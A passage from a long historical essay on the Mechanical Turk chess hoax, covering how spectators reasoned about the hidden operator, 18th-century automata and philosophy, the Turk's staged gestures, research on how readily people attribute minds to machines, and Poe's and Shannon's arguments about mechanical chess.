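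He multiplies each starting figure by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012 for the hidden person, 0.30 for the exhibitor and 0.10 for the machine. He then divides each by their total, 0.412, and gets about 3% for the hidden person, 73% for the exhibitor and 24% for the machine. The graduate concluded roughly the same.

Another spectator starts with the same opinions but thinks that a skilled showman could make an occupied cabinet look empty 90% of the time. After seeing the same display, he puts the probability of a hidden person at 0.54/0.94, or about 57%, only slightly below the 60% he started with.

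With these starting figures, a hidden person remains the most likely explanation as long as the showman had a better than 50% chance of making an occupied cabinet look empty. A spectator didn't need to know about the sliding seat to think the chance was that high. He only needed to remember that he had paid to see a showman, and that showmen tend to be good at making a box look empty.

The calculation also shows how two demonstrations could combine as evidence. Suppose the Turk now makes a move while the exhibitor is across the room, which would happen only 5% of the time if the exhibitor were controlling it.

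| Explanation | At the start | Cabinet looks empty (2% if someone is inside) | Exhibitor then walks away | Cabinet looks empty (90% if someone is inside) | Exhibitor then walks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden person | 60% | 3% | 9% | 57% | 82% |
| Exhibitor | 30% | 73% | 12% | 32% | 2% |
| Machine | 10% | 24% | 79% | 11% | 15% |

The trusting spectator now thinks there is a 79% chance that the machine is playing chess, although he has seen nothing to suggest that a machine could. He largely ruled out a hidden person when he saw the cabinet open, and the exhibitor when he saw him walk across the room. The doubtful spectator, who watched the same walk, is now 82% sure that somebody is inside. Willis reasoned much like the doubtful spectator. He thought the display of machinery was a trick, so when he saw that the exhibitor was too far away to control the figure, he concluded that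 a person was hidden in the cabinet.

Gilmor and the graduate both saw Maelzel walk about and still thought he was somehow controlling the Turk, so they followed neither path.

### Experiments on magic

Psychologists have used magic tricks to study why people miss simple explanations. They haven't tested anything much like the Turk, but two lines of research are relevant.

Hidden space can look empty. When a magician hides a cigarette behind a finger, people find it strangely hard to imagine anything there. Øhrn, Svalebjørg and colleagues (2019), in *A Perceptual Illusion of Empty Space*, argue that the visual system actively constructs this impression, which is more than a lack of information from the eyes. *The illusion of absence*, which uses the effect to explain some road accidents, compares it to the fallacy of taking absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

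In *The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks*, Svalebjørg, Øhrn and Ekroll (2020) showed 75 people online videos of nine tricks, three times each, and asked after every viewing how the trick worked. Three tricks relied on hidden space looking empty. Three relied on the way people mentally complete a partly hidden object, as when two pieces of rope look like one. The other three relied on misdirecting attention or reasoning. Most people worked out the misdirection tricks by the third viewing, but very few worked out either of the other kinds. In an earlier experiment, *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice*, at most 19% of participants had solved each trick that relied on mental completion after three viewings, while at least 42% had solved each of the others.

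In the 2020 study, the researchers couldn't stop people from replaying the videos. All three empty-space tricks also used palming, so the result may be more about hands than about hidden space in general.

A cabinet also hides much more than a hand does. In *The illusory perception of occluded space as empty*, Forster, Hazenberg and colleagues (2025) showed 48 people a scene behind a cover with holes, then the same scene uncovered, with a piece of fruit in it. In each of 180 trials, the participants rated how easily they could imagine that the fruit had been behind the cover and how likely this seemed. The covers hid between 54% and 100% of the scene. Both ratings rose as the covers hid more, so the impression of emptiness was strongest with the smallest covers. People should therefore have had no trouble imagining somebody inside a large closed cabinet, and Windisch says that many visitors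 did.

I doubt this illusion explains much about the Turk. It might have helped hide the narrow trough behind the drawer. But the operator spent the riskiest part of the display behind the machinery in the small compartment, and spectators dismissed that space because it looked full.

The other line of research is about false solutions. In *Magicians fix your mind*, Thomas and Didierjean (2016) had people choose one of six face-down cards, and the magician showed that he had predicted their choice. All six cards were identical. Participants who had first heard the magician suggest that his gestures could influence their choice were less likely to work this out, even when the researchers asked them for a second explanation in case their first was wrong. But once the researchers told them that the gestures played no part, most of them realized that the cards were identical.

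Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn, in *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones*, then tried a more tempting false solution. A magician seemed to send the queen of clubs from the top of the pack to his back pocket. In fact he had a second queen of clubs in the pocket all along. The researchers split 120 students into three groups of 40 and showed each group a different version, live and one student at a time:

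- In one version the magician clumsily pretended to hide the card in his hand before reaching into his pocket. Of those who saw it, 82.5% said that he had palmed the card.
- In another he showed that his hand was empty and never pretended to palm anything. Here 87.5% worked out that there were two queens.
- In the last he pretended to palm the card, then stopped and showed that his hand was empty. Only 60% worked out that there were two queens.

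In the last group only one student in 40 still thought that the magician had palmed the card, so the others had not clung to the false solution. A quarter of the group had no explanation, compared with a tenth of those who had never seen the fake palming. The researchers suggest that the students dropped the palming idea but kept an assumption that came with it, that a single queen had to get to the pocket somehow.

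Maelzel's visits to the cabinet may have worked in a similar way. They made it look as if he was controlling the figure, until he walked away and that seemed impossible. Someone who had spent the evening watching his hands would have been wondering how a signal could get into the cabinet from outside, and might have kept wondering after ruling him out. The comparison is limited, because the students watched a single short trick and most of them found the secret even after the false lead.

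Another difference is that the students who failed had not thought of a second queen, while Windisch and the Oxford graduate did think of a hidden person and gave up the idea after looking inside. Neither seems to have considered that this person could change places while the exhibitor was opening the doors. Windisch searched the corners of the cabinet for a space big enough to hold a child, as though anyone inside would have had to stay in one place.

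## Why did a chess-playing machine seem possible?

Anyone who decided that the cabinet was empty still had to believe that wheels and levers could play chess. By 1770 this was easier to believe because mechanics had spent thirty years building figures that did things people associated only with living bodies. *Eighteenth-Century Wetware* (Riskin, 2023) describes intense interest in producing artificial life from the 1730s to the 1790s. Kempelen's first show in Vienna and his European tour both fell within this period.

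### The flute player and the duck

Jacques Vaucanson built clocks and repaired watches as a child, according to The Public Domain Review's *You Are My Friend*. In 1738 he presented a life-size figure that played a real flute to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. Bellows sent air through its lips, which opened, closed and shifted against the mouthpiece, while its fingers covered and uncovered the holes. Linda Hall Library's *Jacques de Vaucanson* notes that all the working parts except the drive train were part of the figure itself. The drive was in the pedestal, and a description quoted in *The Popular Appeal of Automata* lists a cylinder, a key-frame, fifteen levers, and many steel wires and chains.

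The cylinder stored the music in the positions of its pins, as in a barrel organ or music box. It turned at a steady speed beside a row of levers, each with its own track of pins. When a pin reached its lever, it pushed the lever, which pulled a wire that lifted a finger or opened an air valve. A pin's position along the length of the cylinder determined which part moved, and its position around the circumference determined when. Vaucanson therefore made every decision about a tune before the performance began. The figure had about a dozen tunes and would have played each of them the same way without an audience.

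Vaucanson soon added a mechanical duck that flapped its wings, moved its legs, quacked, ate grain from a bowl and excreted. He advertised it as "eating, drinking, macerating the food, and voiding excrements" in *An account of the mechanism of an automaton*, which J. T. Desaguliers translated for London readers in 1742. He claimed that the grain dissolved in the duck's stomach and passed through pipes to the other end, though not that it nourished the duck. He left the works open to view so that nobody would accuse him of trickery.

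The duck's digestion was fake. In 1783 an observer noticed that the grain never reached the stomach but stayed at the base of the mouth tube. The pause between eating and excreting was also too short for anything to dissolve, so he concluded that somebody loaded the tail beforehand. The conjuror Jean-Eugène Robert-Houdin, who repaired the duck in the 1840s, wrote that he had found a paste of green-dyed breadcrumbs, which a pump pushed out as droppings. Robert-Houdin may have embellished his account, but the earlier observer had independently concluded that the droppings were fake.

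The duck's wings and neck really did work by machinery, so it combined mechanism and trickery, as the Turk did with its ingenious arm and hidden player. Vaucanson's case also weakens Gilmor's argument that the owner of automata as fine as Maelzel's would not stoop to a trick, since Vaucanson was the best mechanic in France and had stooped to one. Kempelen's first audiences could not have known this, because the duck's trick was not exposed until thirteen years after the Turk's debut. To them the duck was further evidence of what machinery could do.

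The historian Jessica Riskin told Stanford University's news service that audiences knew the duck wasn't alive, but thought that "you might one day be able really to produce an artificial creature". Someone who thought so could easily have taken the Turk for the next step toward one.

### The writing boy

The Swiss watchmaker Pierre Jaquet-Droz, his son Henri-Louis and their colleague Jean-Frédéric Leschot finished a more flexible machine in 1774, four years after the Turk's debut. The figure, a small boy at a desk, dips a quill in ink, shakes it and writes.

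Cams, which are discs with uneven edges, store the boy's movements. As a disc turns, a rod resting against its edge rises over the bumps and sinks into the hollows, so the shape of the edge records one movement. Each letter needs three cams. One moves his hand across the paper, another moves it up and down the page, and the third controls how hard the quill presses.

A wheel with forty adjustable pieces determines the order of the letters. The height of each piece sets how far the stack of cams moves, and so which letter's cams meet the rods. The owner can change the pieces to make the boy write any message of up to forty characters without cutting a new cam.

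This is much closer to a modern program than a dozen fixed tunes are, because the same cams can produce any number of messages. But the owner has to choose the message beforehand, so if a visitor asked the boy a question, he would keep writing whatever the owner had set.

The contributor who corrected the Encyclopaedia Britannica suspected every automaton that changed its motions to suit the circumstances. By his rule, the flute player and the Swiss boy were probably genuine and the Turk was not. The rule has exceptions, since an adding machine gives different totals for different numbers, but it worked well for the lifelike figures of his century.

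### Kempelen's speaking machine

Kempelen also built a genuine machine that imitated human speech. In *Lettres De M. Charles Gottlieb De Windisch Sur Le Joueur D'Echecs*, Windisch describes it at an early stage, in 1783. It was a box about the size of a medium birdcage, covered by a curtain, with a small organ bellows beside it. Windisch had heard it clearly pronounce words such as *Papa*, *Roma* and *Madame*, and short phrases such as *Maman aimez-moi*, "Mama, love me". It had trouble only with the letter R. If a listener didn't understand, it repeated the words more slowly, and if he asked again, it repeated them in an impatient tone.

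Windisch noticed that Kempelen slipped a hand under the curtain before each answer. Inside the box, his hands worked springs and valves that shaped the sound. The speaking machine was therefore an instrument that he played like an organ, and the words and the impatience were his own. Windisch told his readers that there was no illusion, and he was right about how the sound was produced.

Other inventors were working on the same problem. Acoustics Today (2019) describes two talking heads that exchanged sentences before Louis XVI at Versailles in September 1783, beginning with a remark about the king giving peace to Europe. Somebody had written the lines in advance, so the heads seemed to reply to each other without having to understand what was said.

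Kempelen planned to make his speaking machine look like a child of five or six. Windisch explains that this would suit its voice, and that people would forgive a child's mistakes in pronunciation. Kempelen evidently understood that a figure's looks affect how people judge what it does, and he had already given his chess machine the figure of a wooden Turk.

Kempelen's other work must have made the Turk more credible too, since people who knew him knew he was a capable engineer. Windisch reports that he had spent most of his fortune on improving the steam engine and had built pumps at Schönbrunn, driven by falling water, that returned some of the water to the palace cascade. Windisch thought the Turk's arm, which gracefully picked up the pieces and set them down, would have made many craftsmen's reputations even if Kempelen had guided it openly with both hands.

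### To the mind what the flute player was to the ear

In the same letters, Windisch wrote that the Turk was to the mind and the eyes what Vaucanson's flute player was to the ear, "but to a much higher degree". The remark was Windisch's own, in a letter he dated from Pressburg (now Bratislava) in September 1783, though some later writers credit it to a spectator in Paris. He exclaimed in the same passage that nobody could conceive a bolder idea than to make a wooden figure that would play chess.

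Nobody who heard the flute player thought that it had composed the tune. A Turk that worked the same way would have played through a game that somebody had planned beforehand, and no opponent would have sat down to that. Comparing the two therefore makes the Turk sound too much like the next model in a series.

Windisch himself denied that winding the springs could explain how the Turk responded to the game. He called this ability to respond its *force directrice* and thought it the machine's greatest merit. The Oxford graduate may have taken the term "directing force" from Windisch.

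### Descartes and La Mettrie

Philosophers were arguing about whether a machine could do what a person does long before the Turk was built. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes argued that animals were machines. He wrote that we could not tell a real ape from a machine with an ape's organs and outward form, but that if a machine looked and acted like a person, two tests would still show that it was a machine.

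One of Descartes's tests for telling a machine from a person was speech. He could easily imagine a machine that produced words in response to what people did to it. It might ask what we wanted if we touched it in one place, and cry out that it was hurt if we touched it in another. But he did not believe that it could arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can.

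Descartes's other test was versatility. A machine might do many things as well as we do or better, but it would fail at others, and the failures would show that it was not acting from knowledge. He argued that reason is a "universal instrument", useful on every occasion, whereas a machine's parts "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". He thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to hold enough arrangements for all the situations of life. He also warned against taking skill at one thing as a sign of a mind, since a clock keeps time more exactly than we can with all our skill and nobody thinks it has one.

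The French physician La Mettrie denied any such divide between people and machines in *Machine Man*, published anonymously in Leiden late in 1747 with 1748 on the title page. He called the soul "an empty word", which an enlightened person should use only for the part of us that thinks. To show that living matter moves by itself, without a soul, he collected cases in which parts of bodies kept moving after death or separation. A frog's heart beats for an hour outside the frog, and after a soldier cut off a rooster's head, La Mettrie saw the bird run into a wall, turn round and keep running.

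La Mettrie argued that if living matter can move itself, then a person differs from an ape in organisation. In the same way, a planetary clock by Huygens needs more wheels and springs than an ordinary watch. Vaucanson, he added, had needed more skill to build his mechanical flute player than his duck. La Mettrie thought a talking man would need still more skill, but that people should no longer regard one as impossible, "especially in the hands of another Prometheus".

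La Mettrie died in 1751 and never saw the Turk. To anyone who took it as genuine, it seemed to support him, since it did what people thought required reason. But it would have passed neither of Descartes' tests. Chess is not speech (the Turk also answered questions, but as a separate act), and the second test was meant to expose machines that could do one thing, such as play chess, and little else. Descartes could therefore have considered the Turk a machine without reason, like a clock.

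The Turk was a bigger problem for his reasoning. A chess player has to respond to an enormous variety of positions, and no cabinet could hold a separate arrangement of parts for each response. So a genuine chess-playing machine would have refuted the claim that machines need a particular arrangement for each action, even if it could not hold a conversation. But a human operator chose the Turk's moves, so it supports neither philosopher.

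### Was it a reasonable guess?

Some people reasoned that machines had already done astonishing things, so one might play chess. They were right that chess can be mechanised. The rules are exact, both players see the whole position, and a definite procedure can pick a move. Around 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built an electromechanical machine that played a king and rook against a human opponent's king. It detected where the opponent's king stood, applied a few rules and gave checkmate without any help. Computers later played the whole game, and Deep Blue beat the world champion.

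La Mettrie was also right that there is no general barrier to a machine playing chess. If people are physical systems and people play chess, then some physical system can play chess. But we can't infer from this which mechanism would do it. La Mettrie had no design for a thinking machine. He admitted that he did not know how simple matter becomes active and organised, and was content not to know.

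The weak point was the idea that a chess-playing machine would need only more wheels than a flute-playing one. Windisch says that the Turk always moved first, so a maker who stored chess on cylinders would need a prepared reply to each of the opponent's 20 possible first moves. If the opponent has about 20 choices on each later turn, usually an underestimate, the maker needs 400 replies by the second turn, 8,000 by the third and 3.2 million by the fifth. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, which reduces the total somewhat, but most games have barely begun after five moves.

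A machine could have performed a few parts of the show from stored sequences, including the knight's tour. If the tour is a closed loop, so that the last square is a knight's move from the first, the same loop works from every starting square. Windisch says Kempelen let spectators put the knight anywhere, and the machine would only have had to join the loop at that square. The endgames are less clear. Windisch saw six small boards in a case, each with a difficult ending that the Turk won whichever side it took. Where most of the opponent's moves are forced, the list of prepared replies might be short enough to build, though the machine would still need a way to detect which move the opponent had made.

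A machine can also calculate its replies instead of storing them. Pascal had built an adding machine in the 1640s, soon after Descartes published his argument. An adding machine with six decimal wheels can add any of a million numbers to any other, a trillion possible sums, without a separate arrangement of parts for each. So Descartes was wrong that a machine needs a separate arrangement for every action. But adding needs only a simple rule about carrying, and in 1770 nobody had a rule for choosing good chess moves that could be built into wheels.

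Willis thought that machinery could hardly manage even the movements of the arm. It would need separate trains of wheels to carry the hand to any of 64 squares, and to capture, it would have to take one piece off the board and then go back for another. He called the difficulties "almost insurmountable", which seems too pessimistic, since the Swiss boy's cams could already guide a pen through the shapes of the letters. Kempelen's magnets and discs registered the opponent's moves, and his pantograph moved the arm. He had no mechanism to choose the reply, so he put a person inside the machine to do it.

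A careful spectator in 1770 could have noticed that no simpler game-playing machine had come before the Turk. Nobody is known to have shown a machine that could play even noughts and crosses, where the replies are few enough to list by hand, yet Kempelen built his chess player in six months.

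## What in the Turk's behavior looked like thought?

Kempelen hid a player in the cabinet and also made the Turk look as if it were choosing its own moves. The figure looked over the board, paused before it moved, nodded when it gave check, tapped the cabinet when its opponent was slow and put back pieces the opponent had moved illegally. After the chess it sometimes answered questions by pointing to letters. Some of this behavior depended on what the hidden player had noticed or decided, and some was only acting.

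### The gestures

Windisch, who watched Kempelen's own shows, wrote that the figure moved its head after each of the opponent's moves and ran its eyes over the whole board. *Observations on the Automaton Chess Player* mentions the same motion at the start and end of Maelzel's games, "as if taking a view of the board". The motion was for show, since the operator followed the game by watching the iron discs below. Both accounts also say that opponents had to put each piece exactly in the middle of its square, because otherwise the hand might miss it or damage its fingers. This rule might have made people doubt that the figure could see, since a player who could see the board would have adjusted its reach to a piece that was off-center.

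The pause was more genuine. After the opponent moved, the figure stayed still for a few moments, "as if meditating its next move". The operator really was thinking, though he also needed the time to update his own small board.

Windisch counted two nods when the Turk attacked the queen and three when it gave check to the king. Later the figure could say *échec* ("check"). Walker dates the voice to Kempelen's tour of the 1780s, while Evans puts it in Maelzel's time. Unlike the glance at the board, the nods for check gave the opponent true information about the game, and whoever made the figure nod had to know that the king was under attack.

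If the opponent took too long, the figure tapped smartly on the cabinet with its right hand. The operator could tell that he was waiting, because no disc had moved. But he may not have been impatient, since Maelzel gave three shows a day and had his own reasons for keeping the games short.

The people who studied the Turk most carefully did not rely on these gestures. The Oxford graduate called the head movements and tapping "a kind of hors d'œuvre", an extra beyond the real achievement. He admired the arm far more, and wrote that its dexterity in castling, where the king and a rook move in one turn, seemed "the result of spontaneous feeling". Willis thought the Turk's movements bore the marks of "an intellectual guidance", and took this as a reason to look for a person. He assumed the hidden player also did the nodding and tapping, with his spare hand.

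### Illegal moves

Opponents often cheated to see what the Turk would do. Dutens moved his queen like a knight, Windisch mentions a bishop moved like a knight, and the graduate mentions a knight moved like a castle. Each time the figure returned the piece to its square, shaking its head or rapping on the cabinet, and then made its own move, so the opponent lost his turn.

Dutens's trick was a good small experiment because he chose the moment and the move himself, so Kempelen could not have known when to make the figure reach for the queen. Something had to register where the queen had gone and detect that queens don't move that way. The operator could do both with his discs and his own board.

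Catching a cheat took only knowledge of the rules, which a beginner can learn in an afternoon. Choosing a good move is much harder. But even people who couldn't judge the chess could enjoy seeing a cheat caught, and the Baltimore audience of 1827 applauded the Turk's rebuke and forgot about the game.

Windisch thought that the inventor, Kempelen, had kept the small advantage of the lost turn for himself because he had too much else to attend to to concentrate on playing well. This reads as though Windisch believed Kempelen was choosing the moves, although he says elsewhere that he cannot explain how the machine worked. Walker's account counts against this idea, because he reports that Kempelen was a weak player, to whom a first-rate player could give the odds of a rook, and that the Turk played much better than he did.

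Later writers made the punishments harsher. Walker's English version of Windisch has the figure confiscate a piece that was moved illegally, while in the French text it only puts the piece back. The story of Napoleon's game in 1809 grew in the same way. Evans reprints a version from the *Cornhill Magazine* of 1885, in which Napoleon makes a false move three times. The Turk bows and corrects him twice, and the third time it sweeps all the chessmen off the board. Napoleon laughs and says he wanted to see what it would do. In Mitchell's version, Napoleon himself sweeps the chessmen off the board, in scorn, after losing.

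The *Cornhill* version is plausible but appeared 76 years after the game. If it is true, the operator, identified in the magazine as the Viennese player Johann Allgaier, remembered the earlier offences, treated the third one differently, and gambled that an emperor would find it funny. The rules of chess do not cover such a response, and it would have given spectators better evidence of a mind than a nod or a tap.

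### The letterboard

Kempelen kept a small board with gold letters in the cabinet. Windisch says that after the chess, Kempelen laid it on the chessboard and the figure answered the spectators' questions by putting its finger on one letter after another. It could answer in English, French and German. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Hindenburg wrote down its conversations in Leipzig and published them in 1784. People asked the Turk how old it was, whether it was married and how it worked.

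Spectators asked their questions aloud and the figure spelled out its answers, so the answers must have been short. The exchange was a text conversation with a hidden person whom the exhibitor presented as a machine.

It is not clear who composed the answers. The operator could presumably have pointed to the letters with the same pantograph he used for chess. If Allen was right that the brass dial belonged to this act, Kempelen may have been signalling to the operator. Windisch's memory of the preparations is not reliable. He noticed Kempelen arranging some parts inside the machine before this act and says he never saw him reach inside it for a chess game, but a few pages earlier he describes Kempelen doing so before a game.

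Descartes thought a machine could never answer whatever anyone might say to it. Anyone who agreed with him should have found the Turk's answers on the letterboard more astonishing than its chess, and should have concluded at once that a person was giving them. Windisch, however, introduces the letterboard as a further amusement for after the game. Walker says that Maelzel dropped it because it came too close to the feats of Toby, a performing pig who spelled out answers. Walker was guessing at Maelzel's motive, but the guess is plausible, since spectators could easily suppose that somebody was prompting a pig and might then have wondered who was prompting the Turk.

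### Prepared endgames

In London the Turk played only endgames at one and three in the afternoon and, according to the graduate, won every time. At eight in the evening it played whole games and usually won. The operator had much less to do in the afternoon. Kempelen had carried six prepared positions, and Maelzel's book had seventeen. As in New York, the positions favoured whoever moved first, which was always the Turk.

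Suppose, for example, that each side is racing to get a pawn to the far end of the board, where it becomes a queen, and each needs the same number of moves. Whoever moves first gets there first, and the new queen may be able to stop the other pawn. An operator could memorize seventeen such positions, while most opponents were seeing theirs for the first time.

The Turk's perfect afternoon record therefore reflected the positions more than the player. Evans quotes Allen's report that the Turk did lose in Philadelphia, to a Mr Daniel Smith, in an endgame known as the Three Pawn Position.

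### The knight's tour

The knight's tour needed even less thought. As the figure moved the knight, a spectator marked the starting square with a white counter and each later one with a red counter, so everyone could check that the knight had visited the whole board. Windisch had tried the tour on his own board and always failed. Mitchell thought the tour caused more wonder than the Turk's successful play.

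Walker explained why the knight's tour, in which a knight visits every square once, shouldn't have impressed audiences. Printed solutions were available, and the operator needed only one that formed a closed loop. Suppose the squares along the loop are numbered from 1 to 64. If the spectator puts the knight on square 40, the operator follows the loop to 64, steps to 1 and goes on to 39. Those 63 moves cover the board, and he could read them all off a diagram.

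The graduate was wrong to credit the Turk's knight's tour to clockwork, but right that it required no judgment once somebody had found the path. Discovering a tour was difficult, and the audience was right to respect that, but somebody had done it long before the show.

The knight's tour also showed that the number of moves did not match the winding of the clockwork. Windisch had understood that the machine could make only ten or twelve moves before Kempelen had to wind it again. Willis noticed that the Turk sometimes made 63 moves on one winding, the length of a knight's tour, and that at other times Maelzel wound it again after three.

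### Full games

Nobody could prepare for a whole game in this way. Mitchell says that Maelzel agreed to a full game only when he was sure of winning. But in London in 1820, he offered to have the Turk play all comers at odds of "pawn and move", meaning that it started without its king's bishop's pawn and let the opponent move first. The operator was Mouret, the French player who later gave the secret away.

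W. Hunneman published fifty of these games, with Maelzel's permission. The Turk won 45, lost 3 and drew 2. In his preface, reprinted in *turkish delights*, Hunneman wrote that the Turk had played nearly three hundred games at these odds since February and lost about six. That is roughly two in a hundred, slightly more than *The Turk at Odds* suggests when it says the Turk hardly lost a game. Hunneman also wrote that the great Philidor could not have played some of the games better.

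*turkish delights* lists Hunneman among the Turk's operators, so he may have had a reason to flatter it. But he doesn't seem to have chosen the games to hide its defeats. If his totals are right, he printed about half of its losses but only a sixth of its games. Readers could also play through the games and judge the moves themselves.

In other years the results depended on the player hidden inside, the opponent and the exhibitor's wishes. Kempelen's Turk lost to the best players of the Café de la Régence in Paris. In Philadelphia it lost a full game to a Mrs Fisher. Allen, whom Evans quotes, says that Maelzel was too gallant to insist on the Turk's usual right to move first against a lady, and that by some accounts he had ordered Schlumberger to lose. Schlumberger also sometimes lost because he had drunk too much wine.

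Maelzel used to say that only three people had ever beaten the Turk: one in Paris, one in Boston and Mrs Fisher. Hunneman's preface refutes this.

Windisch thought that a reasonable spectator should not care whether the Turk won, as long as its moves were correct. He had a point, since a machine that really played chess would have been nearly as astonishing in 1783 even if it lost. But the Turk's wins must have helped to draw spectators.

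### How readily people see minds

The gestures can affect even someone who knows the secret. In *The Trouble with Losing at Chess*, Chatfield describes how Tom Standage, who wrote a history of the Turk, sat opposite a modern reconstruction in Los Angeles and found the illusion "remarkably compelling". Psychologists have found that people also readily see minds in things much simpler than a wooden man.

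In the classic experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, mostly people, who chased, fought or hid from each other. The experimenters told another group to think of the shapes as people, and that group largely agreed that the large triangle was a bully.

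This shows that people need little prompting to describe movement in terms of intentions, but not that the students believed the triangles had intentions. They were describing a film, much as people describe a cartoon, and Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to suggest a story.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came closer to a case of real belief with the program described in *ELIZA* (1966). In its best-known version, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and rearranged the user's words according to a rule. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program found the pattern "you ... me", kept the word between, and asked "What makes you think I hate you?" If it found no keyword, it could use a stock remark or return to something the user had said earlier. It had no model of what the words meant.

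Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This famous story is one anecdote, and she may only have wanted privacy to type something personal. Weizenbaum did not count how many users believed what.

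Surveys do count how many people see a mind in today's chatbots, though the results depend heavily on the question. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds allowed at least some possibility, and people who used it more often tended to allow more. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues reported a plainer question from a 2023 national survey, in which one in five American adults said that some existing AI system was sentient. Many people seem unwilling to rule out a mind in a chatbot, but far fewer say outright that it has one.

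In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), Bongsu Kang and colleagues asked 123 people to judge how conscious Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3 Opus seemed in 99 passages from its conversations. It seemed more conscious to them when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed feelings of its own, and less so when it mainly displayed knowledge. The ratings came from a small group reading extracts from a single system, so the pattern may not hold for people having their own conversations with a chatbot.

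By that standard, the Turk's shows of displeasure should have done more than its chess to make it seem alive. The applause in Baltimore fits this, but nobody tested it by showing audiences the same games with and without the gestures.

### Signs made by a real mind

The research helps explain why people spoke of the Turk as if it were a person. Dutens called it his opponent, the graduate wrote that it appeared to punish inattention, and Windisch joked that one could forgive a wooden player for the rudeness of always moving first. Like Heider and Simmel's students, they may not have meant this literally.

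The Turk's deception worked because the exhibitor persuaded spectators that the cabinet was empty, not because people readily see minds in things. Anyone who sincerely credited the triangles or ELIZA with thoughts was mistaken, since the triangles had no minds and ELIZA understood nothing. With chatbots the question is disputed. But a spectator who felt that something in the room was thinking about the chess was right. His mistake, if he made one, was to suppose that the wheels were doing the thinking. A readiness to see minds could not have caused that mistake, because a person in the cabinet would have satisfied it just as well.

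If anything, the gestures should have made a careful spectator more suspicious. Some were poor evidence either way, since clockwork could easily have turned a head or rolled its eyes, as Vaucanson's duck and the Swiss writing boy show. But nodding only when the king was in check, or putting back only the pieces that had moved illegally, required something that could follow the game.

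## What could be inferred from the moves alone?

Anyone who saw the Turk put back a piece that its opponent had moved illegally had good reason to think that something was following the game. Skeptics argued that it was a person, some because they thought no machine could play chess and others because they thought a machine would have played differently. Both arguments fail, although their conclusion was true. Physical clues, such as the way the winding key turned, were much better evidence of a hidden person, but they had nothing to do with the quality of the chess.

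### Was a chess-playing machine impossible?

Willis thought he could rule out a pure machine without relying on anything he had seen inside the cabinet. He wrote that the movements mechanism produces are "necessarily limited and uniform", and concluded that no machine could vary what it did to suit the changing circumstances of a game. Descartes had made much the same argument about machines and conversation. Willis was right about devices like Vaucanson's flute player, which could only repeat what its maker had put into it.

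Edgar Allan Poe saw Maelzel's show in Richmond, Virginia, in the winter of 1835–36 and wrote about it for the *Southern Literary Messenger*, the magazine he was editing. *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997) reprints the whole essay. Poe said that the matter was open to mathematical proof, but the only proof he gave was a comparison between the Turk and Charles Babbage's calculating machine, which was meant to compute and print astronomical tables. In a calculation, he argued, each step follows necessarily from the data and the steps before it, so it is easy to imagine wheels going through the steps. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the one before, and even if the Turk's own moves were fixed, the "indeterminate will" of its opponent would keep interrupting them.

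Poe confused the rules of chess with a player's way of choosing a move. The rules allow about thirty moves in a typical position, but a player can have a further rule that picks one. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a very simple one, which is to list the legal moves in some standard order and play the first. This is a dreadful way to play, but it gives exactly one move in every position, just as a sum has exactly one answer.

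The opponent's free will is no obstacle either. Once he has moved, the machine can take the new position as data and apply its rule, whatever his reasons for the move. An adding machine likewise works on whatever numbers its user chooses.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, went on to describe a much better rule. The computer stores the board as 64 numbers, one for each square. An empty square is 0, White's six kinds of piece are 1 to 6, and Black's are −1 to −6. In its simplest form, the rule works like this:

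1. The computer lists its own legal moves.
2. For each of them, it lists the opponent's possible replies.
3. It scores every position that could result. In Shannon's rough formula a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. A player loses half a point for each badly placed pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move he has. The computer then subtracts the opponent's total from its own.
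4. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that leaves it worst off, and plays the move for which that worst result is best.

In Shannon's example White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies would leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. If Black then replies unexpectedly, the computer runs the same procedure on the new position and may get a different answer. Willis had said that a machine could never vary its operations in this way.

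The computer can look further ahead by repeating these steps, but each extra move by both sides multiplies the number of possibilities by about a thousand. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at a millionth of a second each. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one complete line of play every millionth of a second would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years to find a perfect first move.

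Computers now play chess well, so Willis and Poe were wrong to claim that no machine ever could. They would have been right to claim only that nobody in their time could build one that did.

Poe's picture of calculating machines was already going out of date when he wrote. Ashford (2017), in *The Mechanical Turk*, points out that Babbage was working on the Analytical Engine, a far more general machine that would take its instructions from punched cards. Babbage never finished it, but Ashford argues that it could in principle have run a chess program. In his 1841 story "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", Poe treated chess as mostly a matter of attention and memory, and complained that people mistake what is complex for what is profound. Ashford wonders whether Poe had heard about the new engine by then. Perhaps he had, but he may just have belittled chess to make his detective's reasoning look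 better.

### Would a machine always win?

Poe also argued that the Turk was not a pure machine because it sometimes lost. A pure machine, he wrote, would always win, since anyone who worked out how to make a machine win one game could extend the same principle to win every game. He thought an inventor who had done so was unlikely to have left the machine incomplete.

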